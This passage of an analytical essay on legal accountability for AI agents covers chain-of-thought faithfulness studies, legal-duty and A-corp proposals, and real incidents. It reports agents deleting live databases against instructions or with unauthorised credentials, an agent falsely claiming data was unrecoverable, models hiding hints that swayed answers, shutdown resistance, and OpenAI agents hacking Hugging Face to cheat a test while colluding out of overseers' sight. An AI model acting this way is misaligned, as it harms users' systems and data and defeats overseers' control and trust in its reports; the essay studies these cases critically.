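Danaher partly agrees, but points out that designers can also build systems that hide how they weigh things. He thinks this is sometimes better for tragic choices because it spares people from facing the trade-off. The two defenses of delegation therefore conflict, and a single decision probably can't provide both benefits. A hospital that wants to spare its managers a painful choice has a reason not to find out exactly how its agent ranked the patients, but a patient who wants an explanation needs that information.

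### Whether an agent's stated reasons are the real ones

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a log can include this text. It often leaves out what actually influenced the answer, so it is not a reliable explanation of a decision. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it includes those influences.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question once as written and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. One kind of hint suggested that the user favored a particular answer, and another offered information the model should not have had. The hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and Young checked whether the model's reasoning in those cases acknowledged the hint.

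The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9% for hints about the user's opinion and 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency. A model's type of training predicted its rate better than its size did. Young took the hints from a 2025 Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, which had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Developers have since released newer models. The results also depend on how researchers classify the cases. When Young classified the same cases by three methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

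Young also searched for keywords showing that a model had noticed the hint. They appeared in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. That may be too strong, because answers are short and a keyword is not always an admission. But the gap matters to the patient, because a refusal letter is like the final answer. It might mention only insufficient evidence while the thinking text, which the patient never sees, discusses the budget.

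Even the thinking text can mislead. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites research that examined models' internal activity and found that some settled on an answer early, then kept writing as if they were still deciding. But Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that reasoning can be useful for monitoring without being perfectly faithful. If the agent wrote that it should refuse expensive claims because the budget was nearly gone, an investigator would have good reason to look further, though the absence of any mention of the budget would prove very little.

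It is safer to test what an agent does than to trust the reasons it gives. Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, also want people to pay more attention to outcomes when they hold AI to account. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) describes a way to test for hidden influences on decisions. Language models acted as recruiters, loan officers and university admissions officers, and the researchers looked for factors that changed the models' decisions by more than chance would explain but that the models did not mention in their reasoning. They found some in the hiring task. A regulator could similarly send the insurer's agent the same invented claim hundreds of times, changing only how much of the budget was left.

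### Why the insurer set that budget

Suppose the regulator finds that refusals rise as the money runs out. The patient would then know what caused the refusal, but not why the insurer set such a tight budget or whether anybody had warned the claims director about it, because the agent's log starts after the budget was set. Similarly, a perfect record of the choices made by Albania's AI "minister" for public contracts, which the government has presented as incorruptible, would not explain why officials had given it particular criteria.

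In the Robodebt case, complete software records would have shown how the government calculated the debts, but not that its own lawyers had warned against the method. It took a Royal Commission to establish that. A log could help the patient's lawyer ask the claims director much more precise questions, but the director would still have to answer them.

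## The case for giving agents legal duties or legal identities

The claims director can be held responsible because the director is a person with legal duties. The agent that refused the infusions has no duties, so legally it did nothing wrong. Some legal scholars want to change this. One proposal would give agents legal duties and require developers to build agents that obey them. Another would register agents as something like companies, with their own money, so that victims could sue them. Neither proposal is meant to excuse deployers, but the second could have that effect.

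### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), argue that the law should give AI agents duties about as broad as people's. They also argue that agents should be designed to follow the law, at least in high-stakes work. Such an agent would work loyally for its deployer but refuse to do anything illegal. Similarly, human employees have to follow instructions only if they are lawful, and are personally liable for wrongs they commit on a manager's orders.

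The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it would do its principal more harm than good. They compare it to the "bad man" in an 1897 essay by the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only as a way to predict penalties. A henchman handling an insurer's claims would refuse a valid one whenever it expected the insurer to save more than it would pay in damages. Higher damages might change its decision, whereas a law-following agent would not make this calculation. O'Keefe and colleagues think there may be a market for henchmen unless the law intervenes.

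Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can now read statutes and court decisions directly, and that developers already instruct their agents to follow the law. Li and colleagues' benchmark suggests that this approach can work, but that its success depends heavily on the model.

Whether a law-following agent would have paid for the infusions depends on which laws it had to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues don't settle on a list, but they care much more about constitutional law, the core of criminal law and basic tort law than about specialized rules. Refusing a covered treatment is a breach of contract, which is not among those priorities. In many American states it is also a tort if the insurer acts in bad faith, but the agent would have to recognize that keeping to a tight budget had become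 bad faith. One suggestion is that an agent in doubt should predict how a court would rule, without counting on its ability to bribe the judge or hide the evidence.

### What a duty means for something that cannot pay

O'Keefe and colleagues propose treating an AI agent as a "legal actor", meaning something that can act in the eyes of the law and that has duties, whether or not it has rights. Breaking a legal duty normally brings a penalty, but the agent in their proposal has no rights and therefore no property, so it cannot pay damages. Courts would judge its conduct against its duties, and the consequences would fall on people and companies. For example, the law could require developers to take reasonable care that their agents follow the law, or make a deployer strictly liable if its agent does not. It could also let people out of bad contracts that a law-breaking agent talked them into.

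O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the fact are enough, partly because companies can arrange to have no assets to pay them with. For high-stakes government work, they would require agents to pass a test before deployment. The test would work like a speed bump, which slows drivers without a police officer having to catch them. The agent would still not be accountable by Bovens's definition, because a court could judge its conduct but the agent itself would face no consequences.

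In the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, Cullen O'Keefe explains the difficulty with regulating only developers and deployers, though that may seem simpler. Existing law does not apply to AI agents, so telling them to follow it gives them no duties to follow. Vicarious liability fits badly for the same reason when the insurer's agent loses a medical report, because the agent has breached no duty of its own. If the agent owed patients reasonable care, the insurer would find it harder to escape liability, since it might have to pay for the agent's carelessness even if it had chosen and supervised the agent well.

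A court could reach the same result by asking whether a human clerk who did the same thing would have committed a wrong. O'Keefe accepts that this might work for now. But it will get harder as agents do things that no clerk could, such as copying themselves, erasing their own memory or dealing with hundreds of people at once. According to a summary by the law firm Jones Walker, the law professor Daniel Gervais and the AI researcher John Nay think courts can instead assign intent and responsibility through an AI system without giving it any legal status. Any of these approaches would work for the lost medical report. A legislature could simply make a deployer liable for whatever would be a wrong if an employee had done it.

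Some critics worry that talk of agents' duties will distract people from the humans behind the agents. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that such talk makes those humans' responsibilities clearer, because the humans are creating and directing a new kind of actor. Like Ayres and Balkin, they want to stop firms from reducing their legal duties by replacing a clerk with an agent. This is a good answer in court, but in public a company could say that its agent had violated its own legal duties, which sounds more like somebody else's fault than a software error does.

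### Why it is hard to say which agent did it

If agents have legal duties, a court needs to know which agent broke them. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine someone in 2030 who lets an AI agent speed up their home internet. The agent makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends out cheap open-source agents to test nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defense contractor's network. The records show that something calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the connections, but nobody admits to running it, and the open-source agents no longer exist.

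Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that a court might want to establish. Thin identity links each action to a human principal, so that a victim has somebody to sue. Thick identity sorts AI copies and programs into separate agents, each with its own stable goals, so that a penalty reaches whichever one made the decision. They explain thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If people always blame Anna for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not change Betty's behavior. But if both twins are satisfied whenever either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the blame for Betty, and only punishing both will work.

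When Palisade Research told models that a computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models act as if their copies' survival matters to them. This is weak evidence, because small changes in wording can affect a model's behavior for many reasons.

One argument for penalizing agents themselves is that deployers cannot watch everything an agent does. If a Wal-Mart employee murders someone, suing Wal-Mart is not enough, since the employee knew the plan and could most easily have stopped it. Similarly, a careful deployer may have no practical way to predict or check each of an agent's decisions. Under this argument, a penalty works if it makes it harder for the agent to reach its goal and the agent takes that into account, even if the agent is not conscious and does not fear punishment.

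### Running the claims agent through an A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose to provide both kinds of identity through the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AI agents run. An A-corp could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. The proposal would require A-corps to have identifiable human owners, but the insurer's case is simplest if we assume that a company can own one too.

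The insurer sets up an A-corp to handle claims, funds it with $1 million and records itself as the owner in a public registry. It gives a top-level agent a secure digital key, and anything the agent signs with that key counts as the A-corp's act. The top-level agent can issue more limited credentials to other agents, allowing one to read medical files and another to approve payments of up to $10,000. A hospital or bank can check these credentials against the registry almost instantly, much as a browser checks that a website is genuine.

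In October the A-corp signs the letter refusing the infusions. The patient looks up its number and finds the insurer. An investigator can trace the signature to a credential and then to the agent that issued it. The A-corp cannot argue, as an employer might about a clerk, that a subordinate agent exceeded its authority, because the law would not treat the subordinate as a separate actor. All this helps the patient little, since the insurer's name was already on the policy, but it would help the defense contractor much more.

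Arbel and colleagues think governments will eventually have to make A-corps compulsory for agents that deal with the public, because a pedestrian cannot check a delivery robot's credentials before it hits them, and some customers would prefer not to know whose agent they are dealing with. The scheme would also need serious penalties for operating without credentials. An action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's credentials, so an agent could otherwise avoid blame by leaving them off.

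If the patient's illness gets worse and a court finds the A-corp liable for $40,000 of harm, the A-corp pays from its $1 million. Arbel and colleagues favor giving A-corps limited liability, like ordinary companies, so the insurer would normally lose no more than its stake. The insurer would still owe the infusions, because the policy is its own contract with the patient. It would also be liable if it had directly told the agent to refuse valid claims, and the patient could argue that it was negligent in setting such a tight budget.

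The threat of losing the $1 million should also influence the agents. They need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so the agent with the key has reason to avoid lawsuits and not to share the key with agents that have other goals. A-corps that choose badly will run out of money and close. Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents with consistent goals, without anyone having to work out which copies belong together. But the threat might not work on the claims agent, whose goal is to keep the year's claim costs within budget. If damages come out of a separate account, they do not count against that goal. And if the A-corp runs out of money, the insurer can start another.

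### Agreeing in advance to take the liability

In *Group agency and artificial intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List proposes a simpler way to make sure that somebody is answerable for what an AI system does. List would have regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its makers have engineered it to function as a moral agent, or if an arrangement transfers liability for its actions to somebody else. The paper compares AI systems to companies and other organized groups, and argues that under certain conditions they might qualify as responsible agents with limited rights.

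A moral agent in this sense must be able to make moral judgments and act on them, know the relevant facts, and control what it does. The insurer would probably find it easier to transfer the liability. Before the agent handled any claims, the insurer would formally accept liability for any harm the agent did, and a patient would not have to prove that anyone had been careless.

Da Silva (2022), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence and liability*, objects to both conditions. Requiring AI to be moral could keep useful medical tools off the market even if they made fewer mistakes than doctors. Transferring liability would make people pay for harm that, by List's own account, they are not fully responsible for. Da Silva notes that, in List's view, some harms, such as hurricane damage, do not need anybody to answer for them.

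It may also be unclear who should bear the liability. Da Silva considers a diagnostic tool that keeps learning after a hospital buys it. Its programmers no longer have contact with it, and the hospital may not notice every change. Nobody has the kind of defined relationship with the tool that members have with a company. Da Silva suggests that no-fault insurance could compensate patients instead.

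This objection is more convincing for the hospital than for the insurer. The insurer chose the budget, keeps the savings and can stop using the agent at any time, so making it accept the losses in advance is hardly unfair. Da Silva thinks the most plausible version of List's proposal would hold the people responsible for a company responsible for what its AI does, which would suit the patient well. No-fault insurance would also pay the patient, but the insurer would not have to explain the budget.

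### When "the agent did it" becomes true

The main objection to A-corps is that they could give deployers the excuse that courts now reject. A company that blames its software usually loses because the software is not a separate legal entity, as the tribunal told Air Canada. An A-corp is a separate legal entity, so if the insurer said that the A-corp had refused the infusions, it would be right about the law and could cite the public registry as evidence.

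The insurer could also save a lot of money this way. In an earlier example, 1,000 wrongful refusals saved it $6 million and did $40 million of harm. Suppose every patient sues the A-corp and wins. The A-corp has only $1 million, so patients receive an average of $1,000 each for an average loss of $40,000. The insurer loses its $1 million stake and is still $5 million ahead, less whatever it pays to patients who also sue under their policies. If the insurer had run the agent itself and the patients had won the same damages, it would have lost $34 million.

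The patient might also be less likely to get an explanation. Arbel and colleagues would let the agent that holds an A-corp's main key settle the A-corp's lawsuits as it saw fit. The patient's lawyer could end up negotiating with an agent, receive a reasonable offer within minutes and never speak to the claims director.

Arbel and colleagues reply that limited liability is still liability and would encourage people to register their agents. They also argue that making owners pay for harm they had no practical way of preventing would not deter anything. That goes too far, because an owner who cannot control an agent can still give it less dangerous work or not use it at all. Arbel and colleagues do accept that legislators could make owners fully liable if experience showed a need.

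### Capital, insurance and the owner's own money

One remedy is to require each A-corp to hold a minimum amount of money. Arbel and colleagues propose no minimum. They expect some customers in high-stakes deals to avoid A-corps that could not pay for the damage they might do, but patients cannot choose which A-corp handles their claims. If all 1,000 patients won, the A-corp would need more than $6 million before the refusals stopped being profitable, and $40 million to compensate everyone in full. A minimum also would not make the A-corp pay for harm to patients who never sue. If only 50 sued and recovered $50,000 each, it would pay $2.5 million no matter how much more it held.

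The insurer might also take the money out as dividends before the claims arrived. Courts can reverse some transfers that cheat creditors, but locking the money in would be safer. Or the insurer could divide its claims among hundreds of small A-corps. Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this, but it will do so only if it is high.

Lawmakers could require insurance instead, and courts can sometimes "pierce the veil", which means making owners pay their company's debts. *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, a 1966 New York case that Arbel and colleagues cite, shows how both can fall short. A pedestrian hit by a taxi sued William Carlton, a shareholder in ten companies that each owned two cabs. Each company carried only the $10,000 of liability insurance that the law required. New York's highest court held that these facts were not enough to make Carlton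 pay personally, and that if the required insurance was too low, the legislature should raise it.

Courts are more willing to pierce the veil when owners commit fraud, mix the company's money with their own or leave it with far too little capital. Arbel and colleagues want judges to be stricter with the owners of A-corps. But an insurer that kept separate accounts and bought the required coverage could hope for the same result as Carlton. The patient would have to pay a lawyer to argue about the insurer's finances before learning whether there was more money to claim.

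Making the owner liable alongside the A-corp would be more reliable. The patient could then sue either of them, and the insurer would have to pay whatever the A-corp could not. Deployers would have less reason to register voluntarily, so registration would probably have to be compulsory from the start. List's transfer agreements could achieve much the same without an A-corp.

If the owner is fully liable, the purpose of the A-corp is less clear. A registry linking every agent to its deployer would provide thin identity without giving agents any money of their own. Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that simpler schemes suggested by other scholars could do this. An A-corp would still be useful for controlling agents that pursue goals their deployers never gave them and could not have detected, but the insurer's agent refused the infusions to stay within a budget the insurer itself had set.

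## What firms have said when their agents caused harm

A-corps do not exist yet, so a firm that wants to disown what its agent did has to do it in words. If the people who predict that firms will do this are right, companies should regularly respond to incidents by saying that an agent acted alone and nobody at the company is to blame. Responses in the best-known cases of 2025 and 2026 were more mixed. The coding company Replit took the blame for its agent, Amazon blamed an employee, and the startup PocketOS blamed its suppliers as well as the agent. OpenAI is the hardest to classify, because it blamed its models but gradually admitted more of its own mistakes.

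### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, spent several days building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and about as many companies. When Lemkin asked why, the agent wrote that it had panicked. It also wrote, incorrectly, that the data could not be restored.

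Lemkin posted the exchange on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied within days. Masad called the deletion "unacceptable", wrote that it should never have been possible, and promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating its users' test databases from their live ones. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan changes without making them.

Keeping those databases apart is a routine precaution, and its absence explains the loss much better than the agent's "panic" does. Lemkin's complaint reached Masad, who had the power to change the product and did so, instead of dwelling on the agent's disobedience or telling Lemkin, the deployer, to be more careful. But Replit lost very little by accepting the blame, because Lemkin got the data back and a refund is cheap compared with a dispute in front of thousands of potential customers.

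### PocketOS and its suppliers

PocketOS makes booking software for car rental companies. In April 2026 its founder, Jer Crane, was using a coding tool called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During routine work, the agent ran into a problem with a login credential. It found a different credential in an unrelated file and used it to delete the company's live database in nine seconds, along with the backups stored in the same place. When customers arrived the next morning to collect their cars, the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

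Crane published a long account that quoted the agent listing the rules it had broken, and news coverage emphasized this "confession". But Crane put more of the blame on two suppliers. Cursor had advertised safeguards that did not stop the deletion, and Railway, which hosted the data, let a single command destroy it without asking for confirmation. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, agreed that this should not have been possible. Railway recovered the data and changed its system to delay such deletions.

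Crane had a good point about Railway. But PocketOS had let an agent work where it could find a very powerful credential, and Crane wrote that nobody there had realized what the credential could do. The rental companies had chosen neither Cursor nor Railway, so PocketOS was the obvious company for them to hold responsible for the disruption that Saturday. Most of Crane's explanation was about other companies, though it was far more detailed than the one Air Canada gave Jake Moffatt.

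### Amazon and "user error"

In December 2025, a tool that customers in part of mainland China used to track their spending on Amazon's cloud services went down for 13 hours. Engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, fix a problem, and Kiro deleted the system to rebuild it. The public learned of the outage about two months later, when the *Financial Times* reported it.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said an engineer had broader permissions than expected, that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool, and that AI's involvement was a coincidence. It also began requiring a second person to review access to live systems.

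Amazon was right that Kiro could not have deleted anything with narrower permissions. But the company is partly responsible for what its engineers are permitted to do, and it made the second review mandatory only after the outage. The *Financial Times* also reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding every week, so the engineer was doing roughly what management had asked. Amazon's claim of "coincidence" is harder to accept, because although a person could have typed the same command, most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live system to repair it.

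Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so blaming the agent would have meant telling customers that its product deletes live systems. The prediction that deployers will disown their agents fits a health insurer, which has no particular reason to protect the agent's reputation. A company that sells the agent it uses has a strong reason to protect it, and is more likely to blame a person, as Elish's moral crumple zone describes. Amazon did not name the engineer, who may therefore have suffered little harm.

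### Five days without a culprit

On July 16, 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced that AI agents had broken into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company had found no tampering with the models it offers to the public. The company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It advised users to replace their access tokens and apologized for any disruption.

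Hugging Face did not know whose agents were involved. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in a CBS News interview (*Transcript*, 2026) that when people think about cyberattacks, they think of nation states and hacker groups, not a prominent American company like OpenAI.

Five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI (2026) said that its models were responsible. It had switched off some safeguards to test how well the models could hack, and they had broken into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Olson (2026) wrote in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* that about 700 agents took part.

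For most of the delay, OpenAI was apparently unaware of the attack rather than concealing it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published that August, says that a security alert on July 19 prompted an investigation, which connected the company's agents to the break-in the next day. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026) cites Reuters' sources, who said that OpenAI was unaware of the attack until Hugging Face announced it. By OpenAI's own dates, it noticed nothing until three days after that announcement. OpenAI's July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally therefore gave the company rather too much credit, since Hugging Face had already detected the attack, contained it and published an account.

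A firm that doesn't know its agent caused harm is hardly less worrying than one that hides it. If OpenAI had never made the connection, Hugging Face might still have a police report and no suspect. Arbel and colleagues' story about an intrusion that nobody can trace to an owner is set in 2030, but Hugging Face was in much the same position for five days in 2026.

In late May, one team at OpenAI saw an agent exchanging messages through a channel it was not supposed to use, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. When a related security problem came up on July 5, the leaders who handled it did not realize that the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have led to a faster response. What the team had seen never reached the people who could have stopped the tests, which is the kind of broken link that Davies describes.

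### What OpenAI admitted, and when

In the title of its July statement, OpenAI said that it and Hugging Face "partner to address security incident during model evaluation". The title did not mention that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. In the text, OpenAI attributed almost every action to the models, writing that they were "hyperfocused" on the test, went to "extreme lengths" and found their way into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not apologize, but it said that it had chosen to run the test without its usual protections, promised tighter controls and offered Hugging Face special access to its models for defense.

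OpenAI released information slowly over several weeks. On July 23 its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and John Schulman, one of the company's founders, were among those asking for details. On July 28 OpenAI added that its agents had also got into four accounts on other services. The next day chief executive Sam Altman was asked whether there might be more victims, and he said there could be.

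In early August two OpenAI employees described the incident at a security conference. They said several times that the AI had acted in a way the company "did not intend", according to Forlini's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026). They also said OpenAI had used 3 million hours of computing on AI chips to investigate. Experts told Forlini that this computing was worth between $4 million and $15 million.

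Nobody seriously suggests that OpenAI intended the attack. But what a company could have found out also matters, as Rubel and colleagues argued about Facebook. OpenAI's August account is unusually frank on this point. The company already had a system for monitoring its models' written reasoning but had not applied it to these tests. The version it was using by August would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI later found that agents could be over 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure when they ran with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses.

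OpenAI wrote in August that the incident "should never have occurred", almost the same words Masad had used about Replit's database. It had paused some training, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. If the monitoring system raises one of its most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These changes cost OpenAI far more than the refund cost Replit, and they directly address what went wrong.

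The August post also described "dangerous actions that no human directed". That is correct, but humans did decide to run the agents without monitors, and OpenAI has not said who made that decision. Both of its statements list only OpenAI as the author. Of the options Bovens lists for dealing with the problem of many hands, OpenAI chose to answer as an organization, and no individual there took responsibility as Masad did.

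OpenAI also let outsiders examine part of what happened. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state that, apart from the redactions they disclose, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. mitú's *Did AI Agents Really Form a ‘Civilization’?* (2026) notes that OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which ended on July 13. This left out the following week, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own network. The investigators could ask questions and pass judgment, as Bovens requires of a forum, but could not impose consequences.

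About 10% of the agents' activity logs had not survived, according to mitú. This weakens the argument that agents leave better records than people do, at least for companies that have not planned to keep their logs. Still, the remaining 90% is far more than investigators usually get from employees' memories.

### What Hugging Face asked for

In late July, Delangue responded to the attack by asking OpenAI for "radical transparency", meaning the full record of what the agents had done, for outside researchers to study. Delangue also asked for $100 million worth of computing power so that developers could build better defenses. According to TechSpot (2026), OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request. The August account quotes many of the agents' messages and some of their reasoning, but OpenAI selected the quotations, and Delangue had asked for the full record.

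Delangue told CBS News that the records matter because they show what engineers asked the agents to do and which steps the agents then took, so other people can judge whether the mistake was a human's, the system's or the AI's. The patient whose infusions an insurer refused would want similar records for the same reason. Delangue thought OpenAI's engineers had most likely made mistakes, and compared the agents to a dishwasher that leaks after somebody puts the wrong product in it.

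Delangue does not appear to have publicly ruled out a lawsuit, though several outlets took the requests as a sign that Hugging Face would not sue. TechSpot's headline said it would not, but the article quotes no such promise from Delangue, and The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* says only that neither demand is a lawsuit. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as believing there was "no malicious intent", which could matter under hacking laws but would not prevent a negligence claim. It also says Hugging Face had not made clear whether it would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement. Delangue later told CBS News that reporting such an attack was mandatory, that cyberattacks by agents must remain illegal, and that it would be dangerous if the companies that create those agents were not accountable.

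Hugging Face had reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI because it needed OpenAI's help to find out what had happened. Delangue praised the two companies' collaboration in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. A victim that depends on the wrongdoer for an explanation may reasonably avoid threatening the wrongdoer before getting one.

### "Rogue" agents and AI "civilizations"

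Headline writers called OpenAI's agents rogue, though the company's July statement did not. Examples include Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, rejected the word "rogue" for OpenAI's agent in Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*. He said the agent had done what OpenAI asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thought "rogue" was fair if it meant only that the agent had gone far beyond what OpenAI wanted, since hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to pass a test. Their disagreement has little to do with who was at fault. Woodward called it slightly reckless to let the agent get so far, and Hobbhahn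 said that a company building AI has to be able to contain it.

A more heated argument began after OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports on August 26. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the events in an essay about successive "civilizations" of agents that conspired while humans remained largely unaware. He wrote that some agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and he compared two of them to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. The Verge's *The rise of AI ‘civilizations’ and the fall of corporate responsibility* objected that such language can shift responsibility for an incident from a company to the AI it built. Olson made the same complaint, adding that talk of "conspiring" agents makes it easy to forget that OpenAI had spotted warning signs months earlier and failed to act on them.

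Patel replied that the agents' behavior is hard to understand without words like "intention" and "collaboration". That is a fair defense of those two words, but a weaker one of "civilization", which neither report had used and which suggests a society with purposes of its own. But Patel was not speaking for OpenAI, and the essay discussed at length how little the company's staff had noticed. A description can make an agent look like the culprit even if nobody is trying to protect its deployer. OpenAI's own August account had used fairly similar language, in a section about an "ecosystem" of agents, some of which had objected to the hacking on ethical grounds.

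The Verge's worry depends on readers blaming the company less, and nobody seems to have tested that with this incident. In bank experiments by Nyilasy and colleagues, participants put more responsibility on a human whose teammate was an AI, which suggests the opposite. Some evidence suggests that labels do matter inside companies.

### Whom managers hold responsible

The economist Emma Wiles and colleagues ran an experiment in which managers, directors and executives reviewed identical documents labeled as the work of an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human employee. Managers who thought an AI employee had done the work were 44% more likely to pass it on for further review instead of checking it themselves, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn’t Answer to Anyone*. One participant's colleagues had an AI system called Kevin, and whenever they found an error, they said Kevin had made a mistake.

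Asking for a second review can be sensible, but if every manager does it, each may assume that somebody else has read the document properly. Discussing the study with Fortune (2026), Matthew Kropp of the Boston Consulting Group said employees felt able to shift accountability onto the technology. Wiles fears that this will spread as companies give agents formal roles. In HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles describes the risk as everyone saying "the agent did it, that's not my problem", and recommends that every agent have a named owner who answers for its mistakes.

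Many companies have apparently not settled who should be held responsible when AI fails at work. A Wharton School study from October 2026 found managers split on the question (Bramwell, 2026, *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?*). Meanwhile, many of these AI systems are gaining autonomy. Three months earlier, *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) had gathered other studies, whose answers included the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

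These findings fit better than the public statements do with the worry that firms will disown what their agents do. A spokesperson must consider how lawyers, customers and reporters will react before blaming an agent. A middle manager who blames an agent like Kevin usually has to convince only a few colleagues, who may be glad to agree.

### The incidents that nobody hears about

Replit accepted responsibility at once, and OpenAI accepted much of it after five weeks. Amazon blamed the user, who was an Amazon employee. PocketOS came closest to blaming the agent, although it blamed Cursor and Railway more. None of the four argued that it owed nothing because an agent had acted alone. Air Canada's argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is still the closest to that. This counts against the simplest prediction, that deployers will blame the agent and refuse any responsibility.

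This evidence doesn't count very heavily, because these incidents are a biased sample. Lemkin and Crane could each reach a large audience on X. The outage at Amazon became public because people who knew about it talked to a newspaper. A complaint from Hugging Face would have been very hard to dismiss. Its own security team used AI to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, and the company was important enough for Nvidia to buy it for $13 billion soon afterward, as Fortune (2026) reported.

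Other cases became known only because firms searched for them. According to Forlini, Anthropic checked its own records after the Hugging Face attack and found three unrelated incidents in which its AI had done something similar. It disclosed them before the end of July. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) describes similar disclosures by Meta and by British government researchers. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and publishing what it found, but its disclosure also shows that a leading developer can have several such incidents without outsiders knowing. Companies that have not searched may have had some too.

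A firm may take longer to explain what happened when the victim is smaller. OpenAI's agents also took over a German-language wiki, where they impersonated moderators and exchanged tips on cheating. According to mitú, which cites Reuters, OpenAI knew about this for weeks before disclosing it. The company said it had treated such cases as a research question and promised a new policy on reporting them.

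Most of these victims could see that something had gone wrong. People soon notice a missing database, and engineers are used to investigating outages and writing up the causes. But to a patient, a letter about insufficient evidence looks like an ordinary refusal. The letter may not mention that an agent wrote it, and the patient cannot compare it with the letters other patients received. If no reporter asks about the letters, the insurer never has to decide whether to blame the agent, an employee or itself. Even Robodebt, which affected hundreds of thousands of people, ran for about four years before the government conceded a case in court.

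## Where liability depends on intent, knowledge or foresight

Suppose a reporter does collect the insurer's letters, and a patient who bought the policy directly decides to sue. A claim for breach of contract would recover the price of the infusions. To recover much more, the patient might have to prove bad faith. In Wisconsin and some other states, that means proving the insurer knew it had no reasonable basis for refusing, or recklessly ignored the lack of one. The log shows that the agent read the doctor's letter and no employee did. If only people can know things, the insurer can truthfully say it didn't know its refusal lacked a reasonable basis.

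California's AB 316 takes away the defense that an AI acted autonomously, but a patient whose claim requires proof of knowledge must still provide it. An agent's autonomy can therefore help its deployer wherever a legal rule depends on what somebody intended, knew or should have foreseen, and it helps most in criminal law.

### Hacking that nobody ordered

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main US federal law against hacking. Its basic offense is intentionally accessing a computer without authorization and obtaining information from it. One of its damage provisions requires only that the defendant caused the damage recklessly, meaning they consciously ignored a serious risk, but they must still have intended the unauthorized access. Under Justice Department rules quoted in CyberScoop's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), prosecutors must be ready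 to show that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

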